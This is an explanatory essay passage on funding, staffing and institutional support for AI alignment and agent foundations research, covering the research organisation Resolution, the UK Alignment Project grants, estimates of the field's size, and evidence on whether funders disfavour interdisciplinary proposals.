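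Resolution found offices and grew to almost 30 staff in its first couple of months, according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after launch. Research directors will have substantial freedom to choose their subjects and hire their own teams, much as professors do, but they will report to Irving.

Resolution can offer researchers some of what a university does. It pays much more than universities and other nonprofits, though it does not match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. It plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused, whereas MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private.

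Training is a weaker point. Resolution did not initially plan to recruit people who needed substantial mentoring. Its founders admitted that this might harm early-career researchers by drawing experienced mentors away from other organisations. Gillen's team plans to take interns and junior researchers later. A doctoral programme would offer them several years of supervision and a qualification that other employers recognise.

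The founders decided against joining an AI company because they might find that alignment is harder than people think, and it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also thought safety research in the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

### Government grants

Irving's colleagues at the AI Security Institute ran the Alignment Project, a fund for research outside the institute. In February 2026 the fund awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and a second round was expected to open in the summer. Grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5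 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI said its contribution gave it no influence over the choice of projects.

The fund covers economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity, among other fields. This makes it easier for academics to apply, because a complexity theorist, for example, can propose work that her own department will recognise. Research on program equilibrium would fit under game theory. A proposal on what it means to suppose that one's own algorithm had a different output would be harder to place, although the list doesn't rule it out.

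MIRI began with problems that confused its researchers and looked for any methods that might help, whereas the fund invites academic specialists to apply their existing methods to alignment. The fund's approach should attract more researchers, but it will probably miss problems that none of the invited fields has good tools for.

### How many people work on agent foundations

There seems to be no census of agent foundations researchers, and the available figures measure different things. MIRI had seven researchers on staff and seven on contract in 2016, though not all of them worked on agent foundations. Resolution's new team started with five. Iliad's conference had room for about 35 people. Some of them may have come from neighbouring subjects, and many people in the field may not have applied.

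A reasonable guess from these figures is that the field has a few dozen regular researchers. The number would be much larger if it included everyone in universities who works on decision theory, bounded rationality or equilibrium. Funding estimates also depend on what is counted. The Alignment Project and Resolution together have well over $100 million, but neither has published a figure for agent foundations alone.

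### Do funders disfavour work that crosses fields?

If funders are generally less likely to support proposals that cross disciplines, agent foundations researchers might have had trouble getting funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 paper in *Nature* by the biologist Lindell Bromham and two colleagues. They studied all 18,476 proposals, successful and unsuccessful, from five consecutive years of the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which funds basic research across the arts and sciences.

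Bromham and her colleagues adapted a measure that biologists use for species diversity. A proposal scored higher if it was spread more evenly across several fields and if those fields were less alike. For example, a project split equally between philosophy and computer science would score higher than one split equally between two branches of computer science. They found that higher-scoring proposals were less likely to be funded, even after allowing for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

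The study's size and its inclusion of failed proposals make the pattern convincing, but they don't explain it. Reviewers may have judged unfamiliar combinations too harshly, or good proposals that span distant fields may be harder to write. The study covers only one funder in one country, and it can't count researchers who never applied because they expected to fail.

In the 2016 review of MIRI, the proof-checking paper, which crossed fields, impressed its only outside reviewer, while the online learning paper, which belonged to a well-established part of computer science, did worse. Prejudice against work between fields does not easily explain these results. One set of papers can't overturn a pattern in 18,476 proposals, but this one shows that a shortage of suitable referees does not always lead to a bad verdict.

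### Applications and refusals

There is no known public record of a university rejecting an agent foundations researcher for a post in the subject because of their field, or of a department considering such a post and deciding not to create it. The documented rejection is of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT.

There is no sign that Yudkowsky formally applied after offering to write a thesis. In his account of looking for work after MIRI, Demski doesn't say whether any of the jobs were at universities.

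The lack of a record is only weak evidence that universities never refused anyone, because hiring committees keep their discussions confidential and unsuccessful candidates rarely publish their rejection letters. Someone could also have applied as a logician or a philosopher and been rejected without learning whether an interest in agent foundations was one of the reasons. Researchers may also have had little wish to apply, as Murfet's decision to give up a tenured post suggests.
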